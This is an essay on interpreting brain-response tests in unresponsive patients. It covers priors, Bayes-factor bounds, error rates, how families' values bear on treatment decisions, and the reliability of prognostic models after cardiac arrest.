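Birch calls a prior "dogmatic" if it is so low that even very strong evidence may not raise the upper limit to 50%, and gives values below 0.001 as an example. With a prior of 0.001 (0.1%), a p-value of 0.001 raises the limit to only 5%, and reaching 50% would take a p-value of about 0.00004. Many tests cannot produce a p-value that low. For example, a program that compares the real result with 999 shuffled versions cannot report a p-value below 0.001, so a clinician who enters this prior cannot get a convincing result from any single recording tested this way.

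To prevent this, Birch wants professional bodies to set an acceptable range. Clinicians would start from the highest realistic estimate of the base rate and depart from it only slightly, for reasons specific to the patient. Wandrey, in *Patient values and inductive risk in disorders of consciousness*, would also start from that estimate, but would standardise the choice and exclude the family's values, partly so that results from different studies remain comparable. Wandrey also warns that if the prior is too high, weak evidence can produce a high probability. With a 90% prior, for example, a p-value of 0.05 gives a probability of at most 96%.

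Both proposals need a good estimate of the base rate, and none exists. Birch suggests about 10% as an illustration, subtracting five chance positives from Claassen's 16 and dividing by the 104 patients. This corrects for false positives but not for responding patients the test missed. If the test detects only 38% of responding patients, as in the six-centre study, 11 true positives imply about 29 responding patients, or 28%. In the table, raising the prior from 10% to 30% at p = 0.05 raises the upper limit from 21% to 51%.

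The six-centre study gives an even wider range. A quarter of its patients without observable command-following tested positive. If r is the share who were truly responding, then:

share testing positive = sensitivity × r + false-call rate × (1 − r)

With a sensitivity of 38%, r is about 60% at a false-call rate of 5% and about 13% at a false-call rate of 23%. Pooling more studies does not solve this problem, because the other studies have the same problem. In the meta-analysis by Gorenshtein and colleagues, active EEG tests were positive in 36% of patients and active fMRI tests in 22%, and the rate for acute settings was 23%. These are rates of positive results, so a hospital that uses one of them as its prior also includes the tests' errors in that prior.

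Another weakness of Birch's advice is that it would anchor the prior probability of *responding*, which the calculation needs, to the base rate of covert *awareness*. Birch would also have professional bodies consider theories on which consciousness can survive very extensive damage to the cortex. If those theories are right, more patients may be aware, but a patient with so little working cortex is unlikely to understand "open and close your hand". The theories are therefore a reason to think that a patient who fails the test may be aware, but not to raise the prior probability that the patient will pass it.

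Clinicians also need to record the prior before they see the result. Otherwise a doctor who distrusts a positive test can lower the prior until the answer looks reasonable. The prior should not draw on the recording being tested either. If a doctor sees well-organised rhythms in an EEG, raises the prior, and then enters the p-value from the same EEG, some of the evidence may count twice.

### What the upper limit cannot show

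The calculation gives a maximum, and the actual probability may be far lower. If responding patients usually produce very strong signals, a p-value just under 0.05 would be unusual for them. Simulations by Sellke and colleagues show that such a value can be less likely when there is a real effect than when there is none. With the strongest signals they simulated, it is about half as likely. A 10% prior would then fall to about 5%, so the "positive" result would be evidence *against* a response, although Birch's formula would still give "at most 21%".

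The ceiling can also be too low, because it depends on an assumption about how p-values are distributed in responding patients. If every responding patient produced a signal of the strength that makes a p-value near 0.05 most likely, the Bayes factor could reach 3.7 instead of 2.5, and the ceiling would be 29%. Even with an agreed prior, a p-value near 0.05 is therefore compatible with a 5% or a 29% probability that the patient is responding.

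A more serious fault for repeated testing is that the bound never falls below 1. Birch proposes multiplying the bounds from several recordings of the same patient. Suppose five recordings each give p = 0.2, so none is positive. Each has a bound of 1.14, and together they raise the limit from 10% to 18%. Ten such recordings would raise it to 30%, so a family would see the reported figure triple after ten failed tests. That is higher than the limit after a single recording at p = 0.05. The limit is still valid if the recordings are independent, but it becomes less informative with every test.

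The formula is also unreliable for large p-values. *On the Interpretation of P-Values* (Sellke, 2017) restricts it to values up to 1/e, or about 0.37, where the bound equals 1. Above 1/e the bound rises again, reaching 3.9 at p = 0.9, which would make a complete failure look like stronger evidence of responding than p = 0.05. Birch states the formula without this restriction, so software that uses it should set the bound to 1 for all p-values above 1/e.

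Finally, any error in the p-value carries over into the calculated probability. The dispute over Cruse's three positive patients shows how large the effect can be. The table shows the probabilities that Birch's formula gives, with a 10% prior, for the p-values from the original analysis and from the reanalysis by Goldfine's team.

| Patient | Upper limit, binomial test | Upper limit, whole blocks shuffled |
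|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 16% |
| 12 | Over 99.9% | 19% |
| 13 | Over 99.9% | 29% |

Both columns use the same patients and recordings. A family told "over 99.9%" could not have known that the figure depended on treating trials in the same block as independent. Converting a p-value into a probability makes it easier to understand, but also makes an invalid p-value more persuasive.

### Using measured error rates instead

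Many of these problems disappear if researchers measure how often the test is positive in patients who are responding and in patients who are not. Dividing the first rate (the sensitivity) by the second (the false-call rate) gives the likelihood ratio for a positive result, which multiplies the prior odds just as a Bayes factor does. For a negative result, the likelihood ratio is the share of responding patients who test negative divided by the share of non-responding patients who test negative. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) recommends a version of this calculation for scientific research in general, using the odds of rejecting a hypothesis correctly rather than incorrectly.

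This example uses a prior of 15% (odds of 0.176) and the sensitivity of 38% that Bodien and colleagues found in patients who could follow commands at the bedside. The table uses false-call rates of 5%, a common target, and 23%, which Gorenshtein and colleagues measured for the Goldfine test.

| False-call rate | Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Positive | 0.38/0.05 = 7.6 | 57% |
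| 5% | Negative | 0.62/0.95 = 0.65 | 10% |
| 23% | Positive | 0.38/0.23 = 1.7 | 23% |
| 23% | Negative | 0.62/0.77 = 0.81 | 12% |

These figures are estimates, not upper limits, and a negative result lowers the probability that the patient is responding. The table shows why a family needs to know which analysis the hospital used. With a false-call rate of 5%, a positive result makes it more likely than not that the patient is responding, but with a false-call rate of 23%, it raises the probability only from 15% to 23%.

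A likelihood ratio for "positive" treats all positive results alike. Sellke and colleagues show why this matters with simulated drug trials in which half of the drugs do nothing. The share of useless drugs could be as low as 5% among all trials with a p-value *below* 0.05, but it is at least 23%, and typically about half, among trials with a p-value *close to* 0.05. Similarly, the 57% probability is an average over weak and strong positives, so it is too high for a patient who only just passed. With the same 15% prior, Birch's formula gives that patient a probability of at most 30%.

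The best solution would combine the two methods by calculating a likelihood ratio for the patient's actual score. Researchers would measure how often scores close to the patient's occur in known responders and in recordings without a response. This requires many more recordings than estimating a single pass rate does, and nobody has collected them for patients with severe brain injuries.

### Why borrowed sensitivities are shaky

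The 38% in the table comes from people who, unlike the patient, could follow commands at the bedside. The test would detect a smaller share of patients who respond only in their brain activity if their injuries are worse, but it might detect a larger share if their thinking is largely intact and only their movement is impaired. The figure also counts patients who passed either fMRI or EEG, and more than half of those who passed had taken both tests. Sensitivity would probably be lower at a hospital that uses EEG alone.

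At a false-call rate of 5%, the probability that a patient with a positive result is responding would fall from 57% to 41% if the sensitivity were 20%, and rise to 68% if it were 60%. If the prior probability could also range from 10% to 30%, the probability after a positive result could range from 31% to 84%.

Combining error rates from different tests is another source of error. The table's 23% probability is for the Goldfine test, but the 38% sensitivity used to calculate it also comes from several other procedures. With the 98% sensitivity that the Goldfine test showed in awake stroke patients, the probability after a positive result would be 43%. Neither probability is right for an unresponsive patient, because 98% is almost certainly too high and 38% is not specific to this test.

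Multiplying the likelihood ratios of five negative results would reduce the probability that a patient is responding from 15% to 2%, but this assumes that the results are independent. They may not be, because a test can miss a patient's response for the same reason every time. Suppose that half of all responding patients produce signals that scalp electrodes can never pick up, and that the test detects the other half 76% of the time, so that its overall sensitivity is still 38%. The probability after five negative results would then be about 10%, the same as after one.

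### Putting the number into words

Even a good estimate is of little use if the family misunderstands it. Birch recommends a probability yardstick, which assigns a fixed phrase to each range of probabilities so that different doctors use the same words for the same number. The example is one that British intelligence analysts use:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
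| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probably | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Birch considers this scale only a starting point, because an outcome can be a realistic possibility at well below 40%, and "likely" covers too wide a range. The scale also has gaps. For example, 23% falls between "highly unlikely" and "unlikely". Birch therefore wants clinicians, families and, where possible, patients to help design a new scale for medical use.

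There is little evidence on which format works best. Citing a 2007 review of health communication by Isaac Lipkus, Birch says that people can put the same number into words in many different ways, and that there is some evidence that people with good numeracy prefer numbers. Preferring numbers does not prove that people understand them, and the review was about health risks in general, not relatives making decisions in intensive care. Researchers could test the formats by showing relatives the same result as a phrase, a percentage or both, and asking how many of 100 such patients they think are responding.

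Birch proposes that the software give both a phrase and a number, and that the clinician choose what suits the family. The sample report states that it is "at most moderately likely that the patient responded to simple commands" during tests at the listed times, with an upper limit of 62%. It adds that this is the probability of responding, not of consciousness, and that a conscious patient may fail to respond for many reasons.

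Most of this wording is good because it names the tests, gives the number and warns against the most likely misreading. But a worried relative could easily overlook "at most". With a 10% prior, a p-value of about 0.005 gives an upper limit of 62%, and the actual probability could be much lower. "At most highly likely" would be worse, because it sounds like good news but rules out almost nothing.

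A report based on measured error rates could give an estimate and its uncertainty. For the woman whose husband tested positive, it might read: "He probably responded to commands during Tuesday's test. Out of 100 patients like him with this result, we would expect about 57 to be responding, but the number could be as low as 31 or as high as 84. We do not know how likely he is to be aware at other times."

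### Responding and awareness need separate statements

In *From detection to decision*, Wang, Xue and Di (2026) stress that a brain response to a command is not direct evidence of experience. They argue that brain recordings reduce uncertainty about whether a patient is merely unable to move, but create new uncertainty about what the signal means. A single "probability of consciousness" would hide that second uncertainty.

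Calculating the probability that a patient is aware also requires the percentages of responding and non-responding patients who are aware. Suppose that 95% of responding patients are aware. The table shows the result for two guesses at the percentage among non-responding patients, using the test with a 5% false-call rate.

| Test result | Probability of responding | Probability of awareness, if 5% of non-responding patients are aware | Probability of awareness, if 40% are |
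|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 57% | 57% | 72% |
| Negative | 10% | 14% | 46% |

After a negative result, the probability of awareness could be 14% or 46%, depending only on a number that nobody knows. Awareness can also be much more likely than a response. A family told that a response is "at most 20% likely" might wrongly conclude that awareness is also at most 20% likely. A report should therefore give the two probabilities in separate sentences, and should state that the probability of awareness is unknown unless its writers can defend an estimate.

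### When a tool should return "no usable result"

Some recordings are too poor to estimate a probability from, and software that can only label them "positive" or "negative" will mislabel them. The six-centre study excluded 16 people whose fMRI or EEG data were uninterpretable, for example because they had moved. Calling them negative would have implied that they had completed a valid test and shown no response.

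A tool should also withhold a result in these situations:

- The patient's EEG is almost flat, and nobody has shown that the analysis is reliable on such recordings. The du Bois rule called about a third of them positive.
- The session was too short for any response to reach the threshold, as it was for many of Cruse's patients under a strict correction.
- The classifier can tell the trials apart before the patient has anything to respond to.
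- The hospital does not know the false-call rate of its exact procedure, including how many runs it counts. Without that rate, nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio.

An unusable recording should leave the probability at the prior, which is 15% in the example above, whereas a negative result reduces it to 10%. If a deaf patient does not react to spoken commands, the negative result is correct because the patient is not responding, but it is not evidence about awareness, and the report should include this caveat.

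Developers need to set the rules for rejecting a recording before anyone sees the result. Otherwise, staff who hope for a response could discard negative recordings as noisy and keep positive ones. Developers should also publish how often the tool returns no result. If a test detects 38% of responding patients with usable recordings, but a fifth of responding patients have no usable recording, it detects only about 30% of all responding patients.

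## Which error is worse, and whose values decide

If a test gives a 57% probability that a patient is responding, someone still has to decide how high the probability must be before staff act on it. That threshold depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If a test reports only "positive" or "negative", its developers have already made part of the decision by choosing the score that counts as positive.

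### The value judgement inside a threshold

Inductive risk is the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a hypothesis on uncertain evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that, because of this risk, scientists cannot avoid value judgements. Hicks gives the simplest version of the argument in *Elliott and Richards, Exploring Inductive Risk*.

1. A decision to accept or reject a hypothesis should take into account the harm an error could cause, such as avoidable deaths.
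2. Weighing that harm requires ethical or practical values, because evidence alone cannot show how bad a harm is.

Therefore, the decision to accept or reject a hypothesis should draw on such values.

A significance threshold is an example. The table shows 100 imaginary patients, 20 of whom are responding, and a test that detects 40% of those 20 at the usual 5% threshold. Scores follow a bell curve in both groups, with averages 1.4 standard deviations apart. The last three columns add up the errors with different weights.

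| Threshold | Misattributed | Missed | Harm if both errors are equally bad | Harm if a missed response is 3 times as bad | Harm if a misattributed response is 3 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 6 | 22 | 34 | 54 |
| 5% | 4 | 12 | 16 | 40 | 24 |
| 1% | 1 | 16 | 17 | 49 | 19 |

Each of the three thresholds does the least harm under one set of weights, and no fact about the EEG shows which weights are right. Software with a 5% default therefore contains a value judgement, even if its developers chose 5% only because it is customary.

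Birch finds value judgements throughout Claassen's 2019 study, for example in how many recordings the team made of each patient and which statistical corrections it applied. The team kept its significance threshold at 0.05, whereas geneticists who search the whole genome for links to a disease use 0.00000005. Claassen's team accepted that several of its positive results were probably wrong, which Birch attributes to an understandable fear of missing responsive patients. Birch objects that researchers and software designers make the judgement once, for everybody, and that families receive only the result, though Birch does not object to the team's values.

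In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. This is a good reason to prefer a probability to a verdict, but values still enter when someone chooses the prior. Birch admits that starting from the highest realistic base rate treats an underestimate as worse than an overestimate.

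### What each error can cost

Andrew Peterson, Damian Cruse, Adrian Owen and colleagues examined both errors in 2015, and Wandrey builds on their account. If doctors miss awareness, relatives and staff may withdraw emotionally from a patient who notices but cannot protest, and life support may end too soon. If doctors wrongly conclude that a patient is aware, relatives may continue treatment and pay for rehabilitation in the false hope of recovery. Many patients also care about the burden on relatives, and when planning their future care they often say they want to spare their families.

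Johnson argues in *Inference and Inductive Risk in Disorders of Consciousness* (2016) that doctors cannot avoid these risks, because diagnosis and prognosis both depend on uncertain inferences. A later book chapter, *Inference and Inductive Risk*, sets out two principles for managing them. Under the first, doctors may accept less uncertainty when a mistake would do more harm, so a diagnosis that could end a life needs stronger evidence than one that changes a therapy timetable. Under the second, doctors may risk less harm when they are more uncertain, which is a reason to avoid irreversible decisions in the first days. Neither principle determines which of the two errors is worse for a particular patient.

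### Is missing awareness always worse?

Many researchers assume that failing to identify consciousness in a patient who has it is worse than attributing it to a patient who doesn't. Birch quotes Joseph Fins and James Bernat on the ethical importance of not failing to identify consciousness, and Wandrey presumes that most people would agree.

In their 2012 study, Cruse and colleagues said it was typical to put more emphasis on avoiding false positives than false negatives, because an inconclusive result is less likely than a positive one to change a patient's care. A year later, Cruse's team opposed stricter corrections to its 2011 results because they might miss responsive patients. The 2012 argument is reasonable for a stable patient whose care will continue anyway. In intensive care, however, the existing plan may be to withdraw treatment, and an inconclusive result would leave that plan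 in place.

Which error is worse also depends on what the patient is asked. *The Potential Role of fNIRS in Evaluating Levels of Consciousness* reviews a method that measures blood oxygen in the brain with near-infrared light. It argues that if doctors asked a patient about ending treatment, detecting an answer the patient never gave would be catastrophic compared with missing a real one. The review reports no known study that had asked such a question.

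Birch expects some families to hope for a response as a sign of recovery and others to fear it as a sign of suffering, although researchers still know little about how common each reaction is. After a false positive, a frightened family may agree to withdraw treatment to end suffering that does not exist, while a hopeful family may continue treatment past what the researchers Jenny and Celia Kitzinger call the "window of opportunity", the period in which stopping a ventilator would lead to a quick death. Death after stopping tube feeding takes much longer and is distressing to watch. Birch adds that US courts are far less likely to approve withdrawal for a minimally conscious patient than for a vegetative one, so a false positive could keep a patient alive against his or her wishes.

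Which error is worse therefore depends on the decision. Failing to detect awareness is much worse than wrongly detecting it when the decision concerns inexpensive, safe care that almost any aware patient would want, such as pain relief.

### Birch's case for involving the family

Birch's argument that families should take part in setting the prior can be reconstructed in five premises.

1. Turning an EEG recording into a result requires a judgement about which error is worse.
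2. Reasonable people disagree about this, and the patient and the family live with the consequences.
3. The judgement should therefore reflect the patient's own values, as far as anyone knows them.
4. If the patient left no clear instructions, the family is usually the best source on those values, though a fallible one.
5. Relatives cannot be expected to choose between statistical corrections, but they can join the discussion in which a clinician sets the prior.

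Therefore, families should take part in that discussion.

The step from the third premise to the fifth is the weak point. A prior describes how likely the patient was to respond, not how bad an error would be. Birch also wants clinical evidence for any departure from the base rate. Relatives can supply such evidence. For example, a husband may know that his wife is deaf in one ear or barely speaks the language of the recorded commands. This would improve the prior, but it would not show which error she would have feared more.

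However, Birch also writes that involving the family can reduce the neglect of the patient's values. This would be hard to achieve through the prior unless those values could change it. Wandrey interprets the proposal as allowing small adjustments to the prior for the patient's attitude to each error, and objects to it for that reason.

### Wandrey's reply

Wandrey's first objection is that values could outweigh the evidence. Most philosophers of science accept that values affect research, but they still want to separate legitimate influence from distortion, a challenge Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt call the "new demarcation problem". According to Heather Douglas, values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but may not count as evidence themselves. For example, a pathologist may consider the harm of a missed cancer when classifying a borderline tissue sample, but may not call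 it cancer because a colleague hopes it is.

Wandrey argues that nobody can say how far values may legitimately influence a prior. Suppose a patient would have dreaded being overlooked, but her injuries are so extensive that the clinician thinks a response unlikely. Birch does not specify how far her values should raise the prior. Specialists also disagree about which parts of the brain consciousness requires, so a prior that one doctor considers realistic may look dogmatic to another. If each patient's prior reflected different values, those values would also affect later estimates of the base rate.

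For a p-value of 0.01, raising the prior from 10% to 15% raises the upper limit under Birch's formula from 47% to 59%. On the British intelligence scale, this moves the upper limit from "realistic possibility" to "likely", although the recording is the same.

The other objections concern surrogates. Relatives often misjudge which treatment a patient would choose, and here they would also have to predict the patient's attitude to diagnostic errors. Wandrey also fears that the burden on relatives would grow, because what they told the doctor would change the evidence they later had to use for a life-or-death decision. A relative who described the patient as wary of false positives might see the probability fall, agree to withdraw treatment, and then feel responsible for both.

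Wandrey acknowledges that some relatives might welcome the extra control. Clinicians could spare relatives the burden by not telling them that their comments affect the prior, but Wandrey rejects this as a lack of transparency. The studies Wandrey cites on surrogates' distress concern medical decisions in general, so whether helping to set a prior would add to their distress is still a guess.

Wandrey wants a standard prior, adjusted only for clinical facts, and wants clinicians to grade the strength of the combined evidence from all tests. The patient's values would then determine how strong the evidence must be for each decision. This follows the philosopher Stephen John's interpretation of the precautionary principle, in which the evidence required depends on how bad an error would be.

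### A threshold for each decision

Decision theory can turn Wandrey's proposal into a formula. Let p be the probability that the patient is aware. If staff act as though the patient is aware, the expected harm is (1 − p) × harm(false positive). If they do not, it is p × harm(false negative). Acting does less expected harm when:

p > harm(false positive) / [harm(false positive) + harm(false negative)]

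If leaving pain untreated is 20 times worse than giving needless pain relief, doctors should treat when the probability that the patient is in pain is above 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%. The ratios in the next table are hypothetical, and people could reasonably choose others.

| Decision | Harm of wrongly not acting, compared with wrongly acting | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the patient what is about to happen | 1,000 times as bad | 0.1% |
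| Ordinary pain relief | 20 times as bad | 5% |
| Strong opioids, which may hide signs of recovery | 3 times as bad | 25% |
| Giving the patient a scarce rehabilitation place | Equally bad | 50% |
| Acting on an apparent "yes" to ending treatment | 1/99 as bad | 99% |

In the last row, p is the probability that the patient really answered "yes".

A negative command test would rarely change the decision about ordinary pain relief, because even the lower of the two earlier estimates of the chance of awareness after such a result, 14%, is well above 5%. Wandrey reports that several clinical guidelines recommend precautionary pain treatment for all patients with disorders of consciousness, including those with no sign of covert awareness. Doctors have failed to take such precautions before. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Birch discusses how infants had major surgery without anaesthesia until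 the 1980s.

### Where the patient's values belong

The formula also shows that values should be kept out of the prior, however well relatives judge, because values that affect both the prior and the threshold are counted twice. Suppose a patient would have considered a missed response three times as bad as a misattributed one, so that staff should act when the probability is above 25%. If the clinician has already raised the prior from 10% to 20% because of the same attitude, the odds after any test are 2.25 times too high. A reported probability of 25% then means a real probability of about 13%, and staff who act on it are treating a missed response as almost seven times as bad.

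The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that people with different attitudes to risk may rationally start from different priors, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*. This could give Birch some support, but Pettigrew's theory concerns the risk of holding inaccurate beliefs. A patient who dreaded years of tube feeding feared a way of living, so the theory gives the clinician no reason to change the prior on that patient's behalf.

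No published reply to Wandrey seems to exist, although Wandrey thanks Birch for comments. Wandrey has the better argument about where the patient's values belong, but part of Birch's objection still holds. Wandrey's standard prior, like Birch's, would treat missing a response as the worse error. A family more worried about falsely detecting a response could allow for this only if it knew how much the prior affected the result.

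One solution is to report the result for both the lowest and the highest defensible prior. With a sensitivity of 38% and a false-call rate of 5%, a positive result means a 46% probability that the patient is responding if the prior is 10%, and 77% if it is 30%. The family could then see how much the answer depends on the prior. The patient's values can also legitimately influence whether to test at all and whether to repeat a failed test, as long as the final report counts every attempt.

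### Why no threshold settles withdrawal

The formula assumes that awareness is a reason to act. Almost everyone would accept this for pain relief, but fewer would for continuing life support. The two imaginary patients below would value continued treatment in opposite ways. Positive numbers mean that continuing is better than stopping.

| | Value of continuing if aware | Value of continuing if unaware | Continue treatment if |
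|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A wants any chance of experience | +2 | −1 | Awareness is more than 33% likely |
| Patient B dreads being trapped, but would accept treatment while unaware for the family's sake | −2 | +1 | Awareness is less than 33% likely |

If awareness is 57% likely, treatment should continue for patient A and stop for patient B. A third patient may want treatment for religious reasons whether or not they are aware, and a fourth may reject it either way, so the probability of awareness is irrelevant to both. Many people would also care more about whether they could recover or were in pain than about whether they were aware. A single threshold for everyone would impose one patient's values on the rest.

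Courts have sometimes treated awareness as a reason to continue treatment even when relatives wanted to stop it. Johnson (2021), in *The Ethics of Uncertainty*, discusses two such patients, both minimally conscious. Robert Wendland's wife asked to end his tube feeding, and in 2001 California's Supreme Court ruled that there was no clear and convincing evidence that he would have wanted this. In England in 2011, a judge refused a similar request from the family of a woman known as M, partly because she had some positive experiences.

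Johnson and Lazaridis (2018), in *The Sources of Uncertainty in Disorders of Consciousness*, argue that better diagnosis would not settle such cases, and that doctors should acknowledge the uncertainty and weigh it alongside the patient's values. McAdams, Conley and Donovan go further in *Cogitas Ergo Es?*, defending a proposal by Fischer and Truog to base decisions on observable features and the patient's values instead of uncertain verdicts about consciousness. This would suit a patient who had said that life was worth living only if they could communicate. It is less helpful for someone whose main fear was hidden suffering, because no observable feature shows whether that is happening.

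### Diagnosing by the highest level any test shows

In the 2020 *European Academy of Neurology guideline on the diagnosis of coma*, Kondziella, Bender and colleagues recommend combining bedside examination, EEG and functional imaging, and diagnosing the highest level of consciousness that any of them shows. The diagnosis itself therefore reflects a preference for overestimating consciousness rather than missing it, because one positive result outweighs any number of negative ones.

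There is a good reason to treat positive and negative results differently. *Indicators and criteria of consciousness* (Farisco, Pennartz and colleagues, 2022) points out that a sign of consciousness can suggest that a patient is conscious, but its absence doesn't show that the patient is unconscious. However, a positive result suggests consciousness only if the sign it reports is really there. If three independent tests each have a 5% false positive rate, the chance that at least one is wrongly positive is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%. If one of the three has a false positive rate of 23%, as the Goldfine test did, that chance rises to about 30%. It would be lower if the tests tended to err on the same patients.

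The rule also finds more responding patients. The next table again assumes that 20 of 100 patients are responding, and that each test detects 40% of them and errs independently of the others.

| Rule for a positive diagnosis | Responses found | Missed | Misattributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, positive | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Three tests, at least one positive | 16 | 4 | 11 |
| Three tests, at least two positive | 7 | 13 | 1 |

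Compared with a single test, the European rule finds eight more responding patients and wrongly identifies seven more. Whether that is an improvement depends on which error is worse, missing a responding patient or wrongly identifying one. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because deafness or aphasia can make a patient fail all three tests.

The rule also discards information. In this example, a patient with one positive and two negative results has about a 44% probability of responding, while a patient with three positives has a 99% probability, yet both receive the same diagnosis. Wandrey would use the rule only when nobody knows the patient's attitude or the family wants the doctors to decide, and then only as a starting point before considering the rest of the evidence. Farisco and colleagues likewise favour a graded judgement based on how well the signs agree.

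Other guidelines rely less on such tests. According to *The importance of instrumental assessment in disorders of consciousness*, the American guideline only weakly recommends EEG and functional imaging, and only when the bedside examination is ambiguous or something may have distorted it. The British guideline excludes them from routine care unless the result would change the patient's treatment. That condition fits the reasoning behind action thresholds, since a test cannot improve a decision that would be the same whatever the result. It also requires doctors and relatives to discuss what they would do with each result before the test.

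## Predictions of recovery that bring themselves about

When doctors propose withdrawing life-sustaining treatment, their main reason is often a forecast that the patient will not wake, or will wake severely disabled. AI models now produce such forecasts, and developers judge the models mainly by how often the forecasts come true. This is a poor test once staff act on a forecast, because if they remove a ventilator after a bad prognosis, the patient will probably die whether or not the prognosis was right.

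### Aware now, recovering later, and recovering enough

A patient's present awareness is a weak predictor of recovery. A sedated man may be unaware two days after a cardiac arrest and go home three weeks later. Conversely, a woman could pass the EEG command test every few months for three years but never move or speak. A forecast that she would not recover would be correct, but if her doctors took it to mean that she was unaware, they might stop treating someone who could follow instructions.

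Recovery may also fall short of what the patient would accept. Suppose a teacher once told her husband that she would rather die than depend on others to wash and feed her. Her doctors now give her a 70% chance of regaining consciousness and a 5% chance of living independently. She will probably recover by her doctors' standard but almost certainly not by her own. The case is hard because she might change her mind once she was living that way, and her husband cannot ask her. Another patient with the same prognosis might want every chance of recognising his grandchildren.

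Most prognostic models have only two outcomes, "good" and "poor", but a model can help both families only if it gives a separate probability for each level of recovery. Some researchers collect the data such a model would need. In *Long‐term outcomes of prolonged disorders of consciousness*, Driessen, Utens and colleagues followed 129 Dutch patients for two years and recorded survival, consciousness and independence as separate outcomes.

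### Inputs, outcomes and the cut between them

Developers train a prognostic model the same way as a diagnostic classifier, but the label is the patient's outcome months later instead of the CRS-R diagnosis. The inputs are measured early in the illness and may be a few bedside facts, such as age and CRS-R score, or several days of EEG.

Many EEG models use data from I-CARE, an international group of hospitals that treat cardiac arrest. *Robust EEG Characteristics for Predicting Neurological Recovery from Coma After Cardiac Arrest* describes 56,676 hours of recordings from 1,020 comatose patients in seven hospitals, along with clinical data such as how long it took to restart the heart. No single EEG pattern is decisive. Burst suppression, in which bursts of activity alternate with near silence, is an ominous pattern. *The International Cardiac Arrest Research Consortium Electroencephalography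 Database* reports it in 97% of patients with a poor outcome, but also in 56% of those with a good one. By those figures, about a quarter of the patients who showed the pattern (207 of 842) had a good outcome.

I-CARE records outcomes on the Cerebral Performance Category (CPC) scale, from 1 (good recovery) to 5 (death). *Biaxialformer* (2025), a model developed on 607 I-CARE patients, uses the common split of 1 and 2 as good outcomes and 3 to 5 as poor. The model is therefore trained to group a survivor who can talk but needs help every day, which is category 3, with patients who died.

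Other studies use the Glasgow Outcome Scale-Extended (GOS-E), which runs from 1 (death) to 8 (full recovery), but they set different cutoffs. The table shows how four common rules would label four survivors.

| Rule for a "good" outcome | Vegetative | Conscious, needs frequent help | Needs some help, can be alone for eight hours | Independent, cannot work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves hospital alive | Good | Good | Good | Good |
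| GOS-E 3 to 8 | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
| GOS-E 4 to 8 | Poor | Poor | Good | Good |
| CPC 1 or 2 | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good |

A family told that the computer predicts a "poor outcome" needs to know how its developers defined that term. Counting only CPC 1 or 2 as a good outcome is close to right for the teacher, but counting GOS-E 3 to 8 is much closer for the grandfather.

### How accurate the models are

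Developers usually report discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients, as an AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who recovered a higher chance of recovery than a randomly chosen patient who did not, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC does not measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted chances match actual recovery rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% chance of recovery will recover.

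*DeepCRI* (2026) describes a program that analyses EEG at the bedside during the first 36 hours after a cardiac arrest. It settles on a good or poor forecast only after sustained evidence in one direction, and otherwise leaves the patient in a grey zone. Its developers trained it on 522 patients and tested it on two further groups. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Test group | Good forecasts | Of these, wrong | Poor forecasts | Of these, wrong | Grey zone |
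|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, 219 patients | 127 | 19 | 52 | 0 | 40 |
| External, 167 patients | 60 | 19 | 40 | 1 | 67 |

Leaving 40% of the external patients without a forecast is sensibly cautious. The developers traced the one poor forecast that proved wrong partly to muscle activity that had contaminated the EEG. However, if staff withdrew treatment from any of the other patients with poor forecasts, those patients' deaths also count as correct predictions.

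Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Data Leakage in EEG-Based Survival Prediction*, tested a model on 500 patients from another cardiac arrest database and reached an AUC of 0.909. They set the threshold so that only 1% of the patients who woke would get a forecast of a poor outcome. At that threshold, the model identified 62% of those who did not wake (95% confidence interval 41% to 69%). The interval is wide because few patients woke. If the test group had the same mix as the whole database, about 125 patients woke, and 1% of them is roughly one person.

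The team had trained both stages of an earlier version of the model on the same patients, which made it look better than it was. Its sensitivity appeared to be above 80% in validation but fell to 32% in the 500 new patients.

In the 2023 CONNECT-ME study, a model used EEG and fMRI to predict which of 87 intensive-care patients would be at least minimally conscious when they left the unit, with an AUC of 0.83. The neurologist Merkler, who reviewed the study, notes that it did not compare the model with an ordinary clinical examination, and that 36% of the patients died in intensive care, mostly after withdrawal of treatment.

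Doctors who combine the test results themselves face the same difficulty. A team in Paris used various scans and recordings to give 349 patients a good, uncertain or unfavourable prognosis. According to the Paris Brain Institute, which announced the results in 2024, none of those with an unfavourable prognosis (about 113 people) had regained consciousness after a year. The prognoses were meant to inform decisions about care, so some of those patients may have died because of their prognosis.

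Feng and Zhang (2026), in *Construction and validation of a prognostic model for clinical outcomes*, report an AUC of 0.922 for a model that predicts outcomes in prolonged disorders of consciousness. They enrolled 304 patients at a Chinese rehabilitation department, dropped 65 with missing data, trained the model on 167 and tested it on 72. They defined a good outcome as GOS-E 3 or higher after a year, which includes people who are conscious but severely disabled.

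This model will probably perform less well in practice, for two reasons. One of its five most influential inputs was the total length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows when the patient is admitted. The outcome also overlaps with the starting diagnosis, since 89 of the 239 patients already showed signs of awareness. A rule that predicted a good outcome only for those 89 would have an AUC of about 0.69. *Prediction of emergence from the minimally conscious state at 6 months* (2026) reports a more modest result for a model that combined nine clinical and EEG measures. Its AUC was 0.772, or 0.735 after correcting for the fact that the model was tested on the patients used to build it.

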